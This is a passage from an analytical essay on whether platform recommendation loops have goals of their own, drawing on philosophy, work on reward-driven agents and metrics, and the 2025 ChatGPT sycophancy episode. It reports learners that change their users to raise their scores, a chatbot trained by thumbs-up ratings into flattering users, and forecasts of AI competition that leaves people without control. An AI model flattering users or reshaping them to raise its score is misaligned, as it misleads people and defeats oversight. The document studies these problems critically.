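The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a weaker test. As MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, he held that we are justified in crediting a system with goals when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Crediting a thermostat with a goal barely helps, because "it turns on the heating below 20°C" predicts just as much. It helps more with a ranking model, which may have millions of numerical settings that nobody can interpret. Someone who assumes that the model is after clicks can guess which of two posts it will put first. Assuming a goal helps a great deal with the whole loop. A regulator who bans autoplay and assumes that the loop pursues watch time will expect another feature to replace autoplay, even without knowing which team will build it.

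An engineer who could calculate everything the model does from its settings would not need to mention clicks, so goals seem to depend on the observer's ignorance. Dennett answered this kind of objection by saying that such an observer would still miss a real pattern. Here the pattern would be that very different models, built by different teams, all put clickable posts first.

### Where the parts came from

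Other philosophers look at a system's history. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. If an app has endless scrolling because it lengthened sessions in a test, then lengthening sessions is its function, even if nobody on the team knew why it worked. Christopher Boorse objected with the example of a scientist who goes to fix a leaking gas hose, breathes in the gas and passes out. The leak continues because it knocked the scientist out, but that isn't its function. Ruth Millikan's 1984 account avoids the problem by requiring a history of copying. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which led to more hearts. The leak has no function on this account because it wasn't copied from earlier leaks.

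Millikan's account suits platform features well, because after an A/B test companies copy the winning version to everyone and delete the loser. The account also assigns different functions at different levels. The function of endless scrolling is to raise the launch metric. The ranking model has the same function if engineers kept it because earlier versions raised that metric, even though its training rewarded only accurate predictions. If the company keeps running experiments because they have increased revenue, the function of the whole loop is to increase revenue. But having a function is not enough for having a goal, since a button may have the function of getting clicks and still do nothing when people stop clicking.

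In a 1988 book, Fred Dretske distinguished a system's own purposes from those of its designer. An old thermostat contains a metal strip that bends with the temperature. The strip controls the heating because an engineer who knew this wired it up that way, so the thermostat has only a goal derived from the engineer's. A rat that has learned to press a lever when a light comes on is different, because its own experience that the light meant food connected the light to the movement.

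A ranking model falls somewhere in between. It learned from data, not from an engineer, to treat a headline in capital letters as a sign of a coming click, much as the rat learned its own connection. But food matters to the rat whatever the experimenter wants, whereas engineers chose clicks as the model's target and could switch it to replies. The model has learned its own means to an end that people gave it. The people in the loop have purposes of their own, but that doesn't show that the loop has a purpose besides theirs or the firm's.

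### Changing the world to see what adapts

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns the question into an experiment by defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock of the right size can block a pipe, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit counts as an agent because it would set different ones if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

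Their simplest example is a mouse on an icy track, with cheese usually at the right-hand end. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left for many trials, the mouse learns to go left. If the ice starts to carry the mouse opposite to the way it sets off most of the time, the mouse learns to set off away from the cheese. To find out what the mouse is after, the experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

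A thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process pass when taken together. Similarly, a trained model whose settings no longer change usually fails, but the model together with its training passes. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them.

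A ranking model retrained daily therefore passes, but what it pursues depends on which changes its training can detect. Suppose a feed can put either a quarrel or a recipe at the top. The quarrel has a 12% chance of a click and the recipe 8%. People who see the quarrel come back an average of three times in the next month, and people who see the recipe come back four times. Engineers train one ranker only on the next click and another on return visits over the month. We swap the two click rates, let both rankers retrain, and see which post each puts at the top. We then restore the click rates and do the same with the return visits.

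| | Next-click ranker shows | Return-visit ranker shows |
|---|---|---|
| Original world | Quarrel | Recipe |
| Click rates swapped | Recipe | Recipe |
| Return visits swapped | Quarrel | Quarrel |

The next-click ranker adapts only to the change in clicks, and the return-visit ranker only to the change in return visits. If the engineers stopped retraining them, both would keep showing what they showed in the original world. The two rankers would then agree in each altered world, so an observer who saw only that world couldn't tell them apart.

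The method can also distinguish a means from an end. If clicks stopped bringing in money, the next-click ranker would keep optimizing for them, while managers would presumably choose another metric. That would make clicks an end for the ranker but a means for the whole loop. Something similar happened when YouTube stopped optimizing for clicks.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the answer depends on which variables the analyst includes. If the analyst leaves out revenue, clicks will look like the loop's final goal. Outsiders are prone to this mistake because they can often observe engagement but rarely what the company hoped to gain from it.

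The test can also reveal an influence on users that the designers thought they had ruled out. Other researchers had proposed that a recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to shift people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the model comes from. If engineers fit it to past data, as they commonly do, a change in how recommendations affect people would change the predictions, and so the recommendations. By the test, the recommender would then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

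### How much does a goal explain?

MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness by degree, following Dennett's idea. For a given goal, they imagine a range of agents that pursue it with different levels of success and are otherwise as random as possible. They then pick the one that best predicts the real system's choices and compare it with guesswork:

score = average of ln(probability the prediction gave to the actual choice) − ln(1 ÷ number of options)

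A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

Suppose the next-click ranker picks the more clickable of two posts for 90% of users and the other post for the rest, to gather data. It scores 0.37 for the goal of getting clicks. Suppose also that for 80% of users, the more clickable post is also more likely to bring them back. The ranker then picks the better post for return visits 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If each choice matters equally, it scores 0.12 for the goal of getting return visits, although its training never took them into account. If the audience changed so that the more clickable post was better for return visits for only half of users, that score would fall to zero even if the ranker stayed the same.

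The measure can therefore detect a goal that merely correlates with the real one. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish the two. They also prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. A loop that can affect revenue only through sessions will thus score at least as high for sessions as for revenue, even if everyone who runs it cares only about revenue.

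Easier goals also produce lower scores. When the researchers enlarged the area that counted as success in a small simulated world, agents that behaved perfectly scored lower for reaching it. Similarly, if almost any feed would bring people back, a feed that does so provides little evidence of a goal.

### Learners that change their own users

A ranker trained on return visits has an obvious incentive to change its users' habits. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied whether short-sighted learners can also end up changing their users. If a company judges a recommender by how well it predicts clicks, the recommender's score can rise either because its predictions improve or because its users change and become easier to predict.

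Krueger and colleagues say that there is an incentive for a behaviour when it would raise the score. The incentive is hidden when the learner would not learn the behaviour even with unlimited training, for example because the training ignores later benefits. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive, but the learner may still not pursue it, perhaps because the behaviour is too hard to learn.

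In one experiment, learners repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. A learner that cooperated lost half a point immediately but gained a full point in the next round. The researchers trained the learners to count only the current round, so they should have defected every time, and they almost always did. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained a group of learners side by side, regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changed how fast they learned. The points stayed the same, and each learner still updated only on the current round, yet in large groups the learners often learned to cooperate. Learners that had been cooperating were receiving the delayed points when the outer loop compared scores, so the loop copied them.

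A learner can keep cooperating without an outer loop, as Q-learning, a standard learning method, did in three of five runs. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to receive good scores while cooperating and may wrongly credit them to the current round.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. They assumed that seeing a story increases people's interest in its subject, and that people visit more often when the top story suits them. With an outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its audience also changed faster and users' interests moved further from where they began. The outer loop caused more change than ordinary training only once accuracy passed about 60%, and caused less below that level. Because the researchers built the drift into the simulation, the result shows that an outer loop can increase drift, but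 not how much real feeds change people.

The ranking model and the whole loop can therefore optimize for different things, even when the metric stays the same. On a platform, A/B tests serve as the outer loop. Suppose one version of a feed gradually gives its test group a taste for short clips, and those users then watch more. If the test runs long enough to detect the increase, the company will release that version, even if the ranking model predicts only the next click and no manager meant to change anyone's taste.

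The researchers tried to hide the incentive again by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of each learner's cooperation went to its successor. This worked well in the simple experiments but not in the news simulation. A company could try something similar by testing each version on people who had not seen it before, as Google's ads team did with its daily samples. A version would then gain no advantage from changing its own test group, but the test would also miss real long-term benefits.

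### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

The management consultant Stafford Beer proposed a much simpler rule in the 1970s: the purpose of a system is what it does. In *What is cybernetics?*, Beer (2002) called this "bald fact" and a better starting point than assumptions about people's good intentions. One of his examples was a carmaker that moved spare parts between garages so slowly that his car developed new faults before the garage had fixed the old ones. The company may have wanted to save money on stock, but to Beer as a customer it was a system for not supplying parts. He accepted that the observer attributes the purpose to the system.

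Some people use the maxim in a stronger sense. Anil Dash, in *Systems* (2024), recommends starting by assuming that a system's results are exactly what it was designed to produce. In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander objected that, by this logic, the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of New York's buses is to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital tries to cure everyone, but cancer is hard to cure, and the buses' emissions are a side effect.

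Many readers defended a milder version, that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, it may be succeeding at a hidden one. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, whose title abbreviates the maxim, Alexander agreed that people should consider this possibility but thought the slogan encouraged them to assume it without looking. He also argued that a purpose can predict behaviour even when a system fails at it. Iran's intelligence service, for example, has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme, but someone who knows that keeping them out is its purpose will still expect it to question security staff and intercept messages. This argument is close to Dennett's test, and it is a good reason not to judge a system by its results alone.

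Aashish Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, answered that individuals have goals and systems have purposes. Reddy separates failures caused by hard problems from failures caused by a system's own incentives. No reorganisation would let a hospital cure every cancer, but a civil service that rewards caution could get faster change by rewarding something else, so its results are a fair guide to its purpose. Alexander considers "goal" and "purpose" synonyms, and would say that the civil service has a goal that its incentives defeat. He does accept that people can speak of the purpose of an undesigned system with no humans in it, so the dispute is mainly about systems that, like a tuning loop, contain people with their own intentions.

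Reddy's distinction makes Beer's maxim more useful for platforms than for hospitals, because a company can change its ranking weights quickly and measure what happens. But the maxim doesn't identify which effect is the purpose. A feed may lengthen sessions, spread quarrels, tire some users and consume electricity. Imagining a changed world, as Kenton and colleagues do, helps us choose among these effects. If quarrels stopped lengthening sessions and recipes lengthened them instead, A/B tests of session length would select for recipes. Longer sessions are therefore the goal, and quarrels are a means to it. To identify the goal, we need to know what the loop would do in other conditions as well as what it does now.

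robotelvis (2025), in *The Purpose of a System is what it Rewards*, suggests looking at rewards instead of results. On a platform, that points straight to the launch metric and the bonuses that depend on it. A commenter objected that rewards can be faulty, and that a local reward can be mistaken for the purpose of the whole. Political parties reward people who raise money, for instance, but they want the money in order to win power. robotelvis agreed that a system may sensibly reward an early sign of success, but expected it to do something to reward the higher goal as well. For a platform, we can therefore check whether any launch or bonus depends on the value that the metric supposedly represents.

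### A goal that other people can replace

The accounts disagree less about whether the loop has a goal than about what the goal is and where it came from.

| Account | Thermostat | Ranking model, retrained daily | Whole loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | The set temperature | Accurate prediction | The target figure, if there is one |
| Usefulness for prediction | Hardly needs a goal | Clicks | The launch metric |
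| Selection history | A function: keeping rooms warm | A function: raising the launch metric | A function: whatever makes the company keep it running |
| Adaptation to a changed world | None without its designers | Clicks, if we include the retraining | Whatever staff would change the metric to protect |
| Dretske's account | A derived goal | A derived goal with learned means | No purpose beyond those of its people or the firm |

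Forecasting the next feature doesn't require the last row. A regulator needs to know what the loop will protect by adapting, which is the same whether or not the goal is derived.

The difference matters more to anyone who wants to change the goal. A derived goal lasts only as long as people keep supplying it. If engineers switch the training target from clicks to return visits, the next retraining produces a ranker optimized for return visits, and nothing in the old ranker prevents this. The whole loop is harder to redirect, because teams may have bonuses and careers that depend on the old metric. But that resistance comes from people with their own reasons, so it doesn't show that the loop has a goal of its own.

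Whether a goal is derived also matters for responsibility. If it is, we can ask who supplied it, and for clicks that is whoever chose the metric. The changed audience in the simulation by Krueger and colleagues is a harder case, because nobody instructed the recommender to change its users, and the outer loop increased the change without any new instruction. Still, somebody decided which learners to copy and by what score. People who set up a selection process like this are responsible for checking what it selects, and they can't do that by examining the ranking model alone.

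## Could the goal belong to no one?

Drivers can jointly produce a traffic jam that none of them wants. The same reasoning, applied to a feed full of quarrels, goes like this:

1. No executive, employee or user wants a feed full of quarrels.
2. The firm has no settled goal that includes one.
3. The tuning loop has only derived goals, which people gave it.
4. So no one is pursuing a feed full of quarrels.

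The argument depends on which outcome we pick. If we replace the quarrels with a high comment count, premise 1 fails wherever a manager has set a target for comments. The premise is more plausible for side effects, but its list of people omits those who write the posts. A political party that attacks its rivals may well want quarrels under its own posts, but it need not want a whole feed of them, so the premise may survive.

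Premise 2 can start out true and become false later if the company learns that its changes increase comments by starting quarrels and keeps the changes for that reason.

Premise 3 supports the conclusion less than it seems to. If people gave the loop its goal, the goal had an owner at some point. It could have lost that owner if everyone who chose the metric has left and nobody remembers why they chose it. The loop might also select for something nobody specified, as the outer loop did in the simulation by Krueger and colleagues.

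The claim that the goal belongs to no one therefore requires a side effect that nobody asked for and that the firm hasn't knowingly accepted, along with an explanation of why that side effect persists.

### Rules that outlast their reasons

In 1940, the sociologist Robert Merton offered one explanation, which he called the displacement of goals. An organisation writes rules to serve a purpose and trains its staff to follow them strictly so that their work is reliable. The staff come to value the rules for their own sake, and apply them even when doing so defeats the purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because his time in Antarctica on Byrd's American expedition had interrupted the five continuous years of residence he needed.

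A launch rule can also become an end in itself. The team that first decides to release whatever raises sessions per user probably has a reason, but people who join five years later may learn only the rule. The Facebook employee who found it "slightly blasphemous" to question ranking was describing something similar. Merton's mechanism explains how an organisation loses sight of its purpose, but his officials still had the goal of following the rule, and many people in such an organisation may have that goal too.

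*Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals*, David Manheim's 2016 essay on Ribbonfarm, starts with goals that were always vague. Manheim used Twitter without any particular aim and found himself drawn towards followers and retweets. When he posted links to his work, adding a picture of an interesting quotation raised his engagement. He then noticed that he was losing readers because people were clicking on the picture instead of the link.

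Manheim could correct himself because, once he thought about it, he knew he wanted readers. A company whose managers have never agreed on a purpose has no such goal to check itself against. Its staff still have to justify their work to one another, and a rising metric is an easy way to do that. Each person may want only to look competent, and together they move the product in a direction nobody chose.

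### Two apps that would both rather stop

Competition can sustain an outcome even when everyone understands it. Suppose two video apps, A and B, each earn $10 million a year from advertising. Each can tune its feed hard for engagement or ease off. Hard tuning costs $3 million a year in engineers, lawsuits and staff who quit, and it takes $5 million of revenue from a rival that has eased off. If both apps tune hard, neither takes revenue from the other, but both still pay the $3 million. The table gives yearly profits in millions of dollars.

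| | B eases off | B tunes hard |
|---|---|---|
| A eases off | A 10, B 10 | A 5, B 12 |
| A tunes hard | A 12, B 5 | A 7, B 7 |

Whatever B does, A earns $2 million more by tuning hard (12 instead of 10, or 7 instead of 5). The same is true for B, so both tune hard and earn $7 million each, although each would earn $10 million if both eased off. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises here because hard tuning takes more from a rival than it costs the app doing it. If it took only $2 million, both apps would ease off without any agreement.

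A regulator could end the race by fining apps $3 million a year for hard tuning. If its rival eased off, an app would then earn $9 million a year by tuning hard and $10 million by easing off. If its rival tuned hard, it would earn $4 million by tuning hard and $5 million by easing off. Both apps would therefore ease off, and neither would pay the fine.

The apps might also restrain themselves. If each threatens to tune hard forever once the other does, an app that breaks the truce gains $2 million in the first year and loses $3 million in every later year. The truce holds as long as both apps value a dollar next year at 40 cents or more today. But each app has to be able to see how the other is tuning its feed, and a newcomer can disrupt the truce at any time.

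Several writers on the risks of AI think that this kind of competition could shape whole societies. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that "you get what you measure". Trial and error can show a campaigner how to make Bob vote for Alice, but it can't help Bob decide whether he should, because nobody can quickly measure whether a vote leads to the society he wants. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well we do these two kinds of task. He thinks people will repair their proxies for a time, but the systems will eventually become too complex to repair by reasoning alone. Repairs will then also need trial and error, guided by another easily measured target. He also expects a country that slows down to fall behind its rivals. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano added that people who dislike what AI systems are doing may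 have no comparably efficient alternative, which leaves them with a hard coordination problem.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, described the general pattern in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. When a group walks to a restaurant, for example, different people may lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the others. Critch tells a story about companies that automate their managers first, then retells it with engineers first. In both versions, companies that automate less fall behind, and people eventually lose control of the economy. Critch treats competitive pressure as a control loop but advises against calling the process an agent, because he thinks that would only cause confusion. On his view, then, a process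 can steer events towards a result without being an agent.

Critch also observes that it can be easier to persuade the whole group to skip the restaurant than to persuade one member. The two apps are in that position, because A loses $2 million if it eases off alone, but each gains $3 million if both do. Competition doesn't always make things worse. Critch cites policy research that found historical precedents for races to the top, and competitive pressures probably differ between industries.

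*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why the pressure could grow. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. A harmful ideology, for example, can do only limited damage while it needs healthy human followers to spread it. If AI replaces people in these roles, that limit disappears, and those who refuse to make the replacement lose out to those who accept it. Kulveit and colleagues cite A/B testing and recommendation algorithms as methods that have already made content more addictive, and they expect AI to find the human weaknesses this exploits more efficiently.

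Staff can restrain a platform in a similar way, as some of Facebook's employees tried to do with MSI. A company that automated most of its tuning loop would have fewer employees who could object.

These are forecasts, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The example of the two apps doesn't need that assumption, but it supports only part of the claim that the goal belongs to no one. The company behind each app decides to tune hard and plans around that decision, so each company has its own goal. Neither wants the combined result, in which both are worse off for a race that neither can win. Competition therefore gives more support to the claim that no one owns an industry's condition than to the same claim about one company's metric.

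### When people adopt the metric

People who work with a metric every day often come to care about it, and there is experimental evidence for this. If a manager comes to care about the metric, the goal of improving it belongs to that manager, even if it began as an accident of measurement. This is a serious problem for the view that the goal belongs to no one.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, studied surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure as if it were the thing it measures. For instance, a manager whose job is to satisfy customers may start to act as though the survey score were satisfaction. The researchers attribute this to substitution, in which people answer an easy question, "What is the score?", instead of a hard one, "Are our customers satisfied?", without noticing the switch. They predicted that managers would do this more when their pay depended on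 a single measure of a strategy than when it depended on several. Two experiments supported the prediction.

A participant who is paid by the score may chase it knowingly, without confusing it with what it measures. But self-interest alone can't explain the tendency, because it persisted when the researchers removed the incentive, and even when chasing the measure cost participants money.

*The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) tested pay again, with 80 online workers playing managers. Each received either fixed pay or pay for performance, and read about a company with either a controlling or a flexible culture. Those on performance pay surrogated more, while culture made no significant difference. With about 20 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of culture.

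Later studies bear more directly on who owns the goal. In a 2013 experiment, Choi and colleagues found that managers were less prone to surrogation, or treating a measure as the strategy itself, if they had helped select the strategy. Merely taking part in the discussion did not have the same effect. Paul Black and colleagues reported in 2021 that showing people a measure can be enough to cause surrogation, even if their pay doesn't favour that measure. Jeff Reinking and colleagues studied 27 managers and found that senior executives design dashboards so that staff will treat the measures as the strategy. In companies like these, executives intend employees to confuse the two, so the goal also has an owner at the top.

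Surrogation doesn't make every effect of a metric someone's goal. A product manager who mistakes comments for friendship is trying to increase comments, so that goal does belong to someone. But the manager still wants friendship and would presumably change course if convinced that the comments were mostly insults, so the insults may be an effect that no one is pursuing.

Metrics can also lead people to deliberately produce outcomes that nobody values for their own sake, as a means of meeting a target. *When Performance Goals Backfire* (Government Executive, 2019) reports on an article by Michael Harris and Bill Tayler about the American bank Wells Fargo. The bank's strategy was to build long-term relationships with customers, and it measured this by how many products each customer held. Under pressure to meet sales quotas, employees opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may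 not have authorised. Even if executives never wanted fake accounts and employees only wanted to keep their jobs, the employees opened the accounts deliberately to meet their quotas.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change, which he calls value capture. Someone with rich values that are hard to put into words enters a setting that supplies a simplified version, usually a number, which comes to dominate their decisions. Someone might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up pacing the bedroom at midnight to reach 10,000 steps. Surrogation involves a mistake about what the measure is, whereas a captured person may know that steps aren't health and care about them anyway. Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but replies that proxies also have advantages.

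In his 2026 book *The Score*, Nguyen asks why scores are enjoyable in games but deadening in institutions. Part of the answer is that players choose a game, care intensely about its points for an evening, and then stop. An employee can't set aside a performance metric so easily. A metric also has to mean the same thing to people in different departments and cities, so it leaves out whatever takes experience or local knowledge to recognise.

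When value capture leads a product manager to adopt the goal of raising comments, that goal is the manager's own by any ordinary standard. People's ambitions are still theirs even if a school or a parent instilled them. So wherever value capture has happened, the goal of raising the metric itself belongs to someone. This doesn't rule out the weaker claim that a goal can have many owners, none of whom ever decided it was worth having.

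### Nobody's goal, nobody's fault?

The idea that the goal belongs to no one is convenient for the people in charge, whether or not it is true. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), former Bank of England economist Dan Davies describes "accountability sinks". An organisation creates one when it hands a decision to a rule or system and leaves nobody answerable for the result, while the people harmed can't reach anyone able to change it. Davies gives the example of 440 squirrels that arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1999 without the right papers. Airline staff followed instructions and killed them in an industrial shredder, and nobody seems to have considered whether they should.

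A launch metric can serve as an accountability sink. Suppose a user complains that a feed has become unbearable. The support agent can't change the ranking. The engineer explains that the model learned from users' own behaviour, and the product manager adds that the change passed its test. All of this may be true, and the complaint still changes nothing. But somebody chose the test and can replace it. In *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019), the business writer Michael Schrage compared blaming metrics to blaming speedometers for drunk driving, and argued that critics who do so portray top managers as innocent victims.

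People can sometimes prevent an outcome that no one aims at. A driver in a traffic jam doesn't want the jam and can't clear it. The city engineer who sets the traffic lights may not want it either, but could have prevented it. Saying "We never intended this" responds to the charge of aiming at a harm, but not to the charge of failing to prevent one.

Executives who appeal to competition argue instead that they had no choice. App A can't end the race alone, because B will keep tuning hard, but A can ease off at a cost of $2 million a year. If A can survive on $5 million, it has a choice, though an expensive one. If it needs $6 million, easing off means closing, and its users will probably move to B. The defence comes close to working only in this second case, and even then A could ask for a rule that binds both apps.

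The largest platforms have had more freedom than that. Meta made a profit of more than $60 billion in 2024, and Zuckerberg controls a majority of its shareholder votes, so other shareholders can't vote him out. YouTube gave up a fifth of its views in 2012 and continued to grow. Meta did face pressure from TikTok, but an executive who says rivals left no choice should be able to estimate how many users the company would otherwise have lost.

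### Which cases fit?

| Outcome | Did anyone aim at it? | Who could have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| More time on Facebook in 2016 | Yes, Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg |
| Fake accounts at Wells Fargo | Yes, employees, as a way to meet quotas | The bank's executives |
| Angry posts in the first months of MSI | Probably no one at Facebook | Facebook, once staff noticed |
| Changed tastes in the news-site simulation | No | Whoever ran the outer loop |
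| The race between the two apps | No | Both apps together, or a regulator |

The idea that the goal belongs to no one fails in the first two cases, though it fits the early months of MSI fairly well if we set aside the publishers and parties who profited from the anger. At least one employee had warned that the weights might favour controversy, but the warning did not establish that they would, and nothing in the leaked documents suggests that the team wanted angrier posts. Once Facebook's data scientists had confirmed the problem with angry reactions in 2019, keeping the weight of those reactions above zero was a decision, whatever the reasons. Similarly, Musk may not have wanted the negativity in X's feed, but he knew about it and had the authority to change the weights.

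Within one company, an outcome can belong to no one only until somebody with the power to change it understands it. The simulated news site is an example for as long as nobody checks what the outer loop is selecting. The two apps are the best example, because their race can continue for years after executives at both companies understand it and want it to stop.

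## Who overrules the metric when it misleads?

When a metric rises while the thing it stands for visibly gets worse, the company's response is a practical test of who owns the goal. We can look at who notices the gap, who has the power to act, and what they restore.

The test follows from the idea that a system's goal is whatever it returns to after a disturbance, as a thermostat returns a room to its set temperature. When a company's metric conflicts with its stated purpose, staff have to give up some of one to restore the other.

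Suppose a fault makes the skip button in a video app unreliable. Viewing rises from 50 to 55 minutes a day, while the share of satisfied users falls from 70% to 60%. One company repairs the button and accepts 50 minutes. Another leaves the fault alone. A third repairs the button, then assigns engineers to get viewing back to 55 minutes some other way. On the day of the repair, the first and third companies look the same, so an observer has to keep watching to tell them apart. The third company cares about satisfaction, but as a limit on how it pursues viewing time.

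A company may also make a repair only to protect its reputation after bad publicity. Repairs it makes before any outsider complains are better evidence. Some repairs change very little. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that the states, in their case against Meta, accused Adam Mosseri of promoting "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close Instagram, when very few of them used it. The test can also mislead in the other direction, because a company may sincerely want to fix a problem but not know how.

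### ChatGPT learns to flatter

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstruct the episode from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In early 2023, OpenAI had begun tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure.

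That month, engineers built many candidate updates to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and A/B tested the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company chose to launch because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". (Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear.)

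The same post explains how the flattery probably got into the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, software rates them using several reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals' relative weights shape the result, much as weights do in a feed. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

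Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can criticise or praise it. The weight on the main signal stays at 1.

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs weigh 0.25 | Total if thumbs weigh 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 8 | 5 | 9.25 | 13 |
| Flattery | 6 | 9 | 8.25 | 15 |

Once the weight on thumbs ratings passes 0.5, training favours flattery, even though the main signal still scores honesty higher and nobody asked for a flattering model. OpenAI also noted that each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, so testing the changes separately would not have revealed their combined effect.

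OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but its launch process had no test for it, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Accounts differ on how clear the internal warning was. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing three employees, that Model Behavior created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI overrode a specific objection. In both accounts, the people who noticed something wrong couldn't stop the launch. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, the software developer Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust A/B tests and automated evaluations over its testers.

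### What OpenAI restored

Users complained at once. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

OpenAI gave up a measured gain in daily returns, which is evidence that it didn't put returns above everything else. But it was also facing public ridicule, and the version it restored, called GG and dating from late March, was a compromise. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and those included GG. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

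The company was slower to deal with a less public problem. In March, Altman and other leaders had received emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, a default model that was less validating and challenged delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. Publicity could explain why one correction took days and the other months, but so could the work involved, since OpenAI already had GG but had to build GPT-5. It also wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it had no good count of the people affected.

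OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A longer post on 2 May went further, committing the company to block a launch over problems such as deception or a model's personality, even if the A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an opt-in early trial to gather users' feedback.

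Under the new rule, an objection like Model Behavior's could be enough to stop a release, but only if leaders are willing to accept it when usage figures favour launching. Measuring long-term satisfaction still requires a proxy.

Some users found GPT-5 colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". According to four employees, he wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

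Like the third video company, OpenAI removed one cause of frequent use, kept frequent use as a target, and looked for other ways to raise it. This doesn't imply that OpenAI wanted the flattery back, since a team can attract 5% more people by making a chatbot more accurate. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company pays attention to whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Zuckerberg made a similar assumption when he defended time spent. But HH had shown that a chatbot can also bring people back by flattering them, so after April OpenAI needed to check that assumption. It could do so by comparing how often people return with how they later rate the advice they received.

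Around the same time, Altman said that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax some restrictions. Customers can now choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "candid" or "friendly". This respects customers' stated preferences, but it also lets those who miss the flattery ask for something close to it.

### The settlement between Meta and the states

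When a company doesn't correct itself, a court or regulator may do it instead. On 26 August 2026, a federal judge in Oakland entered a consent judgment, a settlement that becomes a court order, between Meta and the states. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) sets out the main terms for users under 18:

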